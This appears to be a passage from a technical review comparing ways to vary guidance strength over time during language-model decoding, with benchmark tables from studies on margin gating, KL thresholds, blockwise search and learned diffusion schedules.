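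In multiple-choice scoring, the text of each option is fixed, so a distorted probability affects only the comparison between options, whereas in generation a badly chosen token also affects every later token. But the range of 0.2 to 0.3 isn't a general limit. On competition mathematics, where the decoder sampled solutions instead of always taking the top token, the two Ouro models trained for reasoning used a fixed strength of 0.5 and gained 5 to 7 points on average.

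The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with fixed and with margin-gated strength. For Ouro-2.6B, the mathematics tests used the reasoning version. Huginn, another looped model, used 32 passes.

| Test and model | Unguided | Fixed strength | Margin-gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics, Ouro-2.6B | 61.9 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, Ouro-2.6B | 49.6 | 58.3 | 56.9 |
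| HumanEval, Ouro-2.6B | 75.6 | 77.4 | 79.9 |
| HumanEval, Huginn | 23.2 | 27.4 | 28.7 |
| MBPP programming, Huginn | 42.1 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

Most of the gain came from guidance itself, and the gate added little consistent improvement. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. On the seven multiple-choice benchmarks, guidance with the gate had a higher average gain than guidance without it in six of seven model configurations, but never by more than half a point. Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the effect on fluency is unknown.

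The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of weaker guidance from that of better-placed guidance. In the AIME tests, Ouro-2.6B's fixed strength was 0.5 and the gate's maximum was 1.5. The gate's average strength matches the fixed strength only if the typical margin between the top two tokens is about two-thirds, and Liu and colleagues do not report that average strength.

The gate also cannot prevent overshoot at contested choices, because it applies nearly full strength there, so the maximum strength still needs tuning. On ARC-Challenge, raising the fixed strength from 0.5 to 1 cut the gain on Ouro-1.4B's least certain questions from 6.4 to 3.9 points. The gate cannot correct confident mistakes either. If a base model gives an insult a probability of 0.95, a margin gate nearly switches off guidance against toxicity where it is most needed.

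### Early tokens and KL thresholds

A decoder can also concentrate guidance where two versions of a model disagree. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, used a Llama-3 8B model before and after preference training. Their score is the log of the ratio between a token's probabilities in the two versions, so λ = 0 gives the untrained version and λ = 1 the trained one. They compared a constant λ with two rules that switch it on and off:

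early-token control: λ = 1 for the first t tokens, then 0

KL-threshold control: λ = 1 where KL(trained ‖ untrained) > b, otherwise 0

Early-token control relies on their finding that the divergence between the two versions was large at the start of a response and much smaller later. Preference data showed a similar pattern. A reward model trained on the first 40% of each response in one dataset ranked 76.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 75.9% for a model trained on full responses. Accuracy fell to 69.9% when the model was trained on only the first 25%.

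On 1,000 instructions, with a separate reward model as the grader, both rules gave more reward than a constant λ at the same total KL divergence. Because this comparison holds the amount of guidance fixed, the gain comes from where the guidance is applied. But Qi and colleagues did not measure fluency. The grader's scores may also depend mostly on the opening of a response, which would favour early guidance. The researchers warn that concentrating guidance on early tokens may improve the metrics while moving responses further from what people want.

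KL divergence has one advantage over entropy as a signal, which is that when the guided and unguided distributions are equally unsure between "big" and "large", the divergence is zero and the decoder applies no guidance. But a large divergence can also come from an error in the score. In the opening example at λ = 5, the two distributions differ by 0.51 nats after "a lot" and by 0.11 nats at the choice between "slow" and "kind". A threshold of 0.3 would therefore apply guidance only after "a lot", where it does harm.

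### Dividing a search budget unevenly

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* varies the search width instead of the weight, by drawing more samples for some blocks than for others. The number of samples for block i is

n_i = n₁ × g^(i−1)

A decay schedule has g below 1 and spends most of the budget on the opening. A growth schedule does the reverse, and a uniform schedule divides the budget equally. With 12 samples for four blocks, for example, a decay schedule might use 6, 3, 2 and 1, while a uniform schedule would use 3 for each block.

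The argument for decaying the guidance weight is that the reward varies most among possible openings. On 50 prompts, the variance of the reward across samples was 46% lower at the second block than at the first, and over 75% lower at the fourth. The standard deviation at the fourth block is therefore about half that at the first, so choosing among the same number of samples raises the reward about half as much.

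The table gives reward and then perplexity for DeepSeek-7B under each schedule.

| Schedule | Harmlessness | Positive sentiment | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | 0.23 / 10.65 | 0.99 / 12.03 | 0.31 / 10.12 |
| Uniform | 0.20 / 10.55 | 0.99 / 11.81 | 0.29 / 10.08 |
| Growth | 0.22 / 10.60 | 0.96 / 12.28 | 0.27 / 10.39 |

The decay schedule earned the highest or joint-highest reward on every task, but the differences were small, and the growth schedule earned a higher reward than the uniform one on harmlessness. Perplexity differed by less than 0.5 between schedules, and diversity and coherence differed by at most 0.03. Concentrating the search early in generation therefore had almost no effect on fluency.

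The advantage of decay was clearer with beam search. Across four models on the HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the guided response to the base model's in 79% to 86% of comparisons when the widths decayed, 76% to 83% when they were uniform, and 73% to 78% when they grew. The order was the same for all four models.

Schedules with the same number of samples can apply different amounts of guidance. Under the KL bound for blockwise selection, drawing three samples for each of four blocks gives a total divergence of at most 1.73 nats, whereas drawing 6, 3, 2 and 1 gives at most 1.58. Any advantage of decay over the constant schedule is therefore unlikely to come from moving further from the base model. Reversing the order to 1, 2, 3 and 6 changes neither the sample count nor the bound, so comparing decay with growth is a good way to isolate the effect of where the samples are placed.

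### A learned schedule for masked diffusion

Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, used reinforcement learning to train a small network that sets the classifier-free guidance scale for the masked diffusion model LLaDA. The network chooses among 13 scales from γ = 1 to γ = 4 at 30 points during generation. Its inputs include the share of positions still masked, the model's average confidence, the previous scale and progress on the task, such as the share of required keywords already present. The reward is given only when the text is complete, and combines success on the task with perplexity and, where relevant, how well the text preserves the original meaning.

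After training, Zhou and Van de Cruys sample many runs of the network and average the scales at each point. This gives one fixed schedule per task, which does not adapt to the individual text. They compare it with the best constant scale (γ = 2 for length and 2.5 for the other tasks) and with several hand-made schedules, including linear ones between γ = 1 and γ = 4. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, followed by perplexity under GPT-2, on 500 test examples per task.

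| Task | Constant | Linear rise | Linear fall | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include ten keywords | 71.4 / 61 | 73.8 / 62 | 66.2 / 89 | 74.6 / 56 |
| Shorten to a set length | 76.0 / 302 | 85.4 / 375 | 65.6 / 397 | 92.8 / 206 |
| Positive to negative | 99.0 / 185 | 98.6 / 346 | 98.4 / 165 | 99.4 / 145 |
| Negative to positive | 32.8 / 137 | 38.0 / 301 | 27.0 / 99 | 40.2 / 110 |

The learned schedule improved both success and perplexity on all four tasks. The largest gain was on length, where success rose by 16.8 points and perplexity fell by about a third. The 3.2-point gain on keywords is within the margin of error.

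The linear schedules help to separate the effect of how much guidance is applied from the effect of when it is applied. Rising and falling schedules over the same range both average γ = 2.5, which is also the constant scale on three of the tasks. Yet the rising schedule turned negative reviews positive 38% of the time, compared with 27% for the falling one, and its perplexity was three times as high. Timing therefore matters even when the average is the same, but a hand-made schedule often only trades control and fluency one for the other, as some schedules for images did.

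The learned schedules rise and then fall for keywords and length, and mostly fall for sentiment. For turning positive reviews negative, the scale starts near 3.5 and drops quickly. The average scale may therefore be lower than in the constant baseline. Part of the fluency gain may come from this weaker guidance, which would fit the earlier finding that guidance can often stop well before the text is complete. The training reward also includes perplexity, so the lower perplexity is not independent evidence of better writing. Zhou and Van de Cruys did not report a diversity score either.

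### Less guidance or better-placed guidance

To show that the placement of guidance matters, a study has to hold either its amount or the quality of the text constant. The studies above did this to different degrees.

| Study | What sets the strength | What the comparison holds equal | Fluency measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Entropy of the base model and classifier | Grammar score | Grammar classifier, human raters |
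| Liu and colleagues | Margin between the top two tokens | Neither amount nor quality | None |
| Qi and colleagues | Position, or KL divergence | Total KL divergence | None |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | Position of the block | Number of samples | Perplexity, diversity, coherence |
| Zhou and Van de Cruys | Learned schedule over denoising steps | Average scale, for the linear schedules only | Perplexity |

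The strongest evidence that the timing of guidance matters comes from comparing schedules that differ only in order, such as decay against growth and rising against falling scales. Tests at equal grammar and equal KL divergence also support this. But of the two studies that controlled the amount of guidance most directly, one found no measurable change in fluency and the other did not measure it. The learned schedule improved fluency the most, but its average strength may also have been lower.

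The rules based on entropy, margins or KL divergence need a stricter test. A decoder could record the weights a rule sets for a response, shuffle them across positions and generate the response again with the shuffled weights. The average weight would stay the same, so any remaining advantage of the original order would have to come from where the rule applied more or less guidance.
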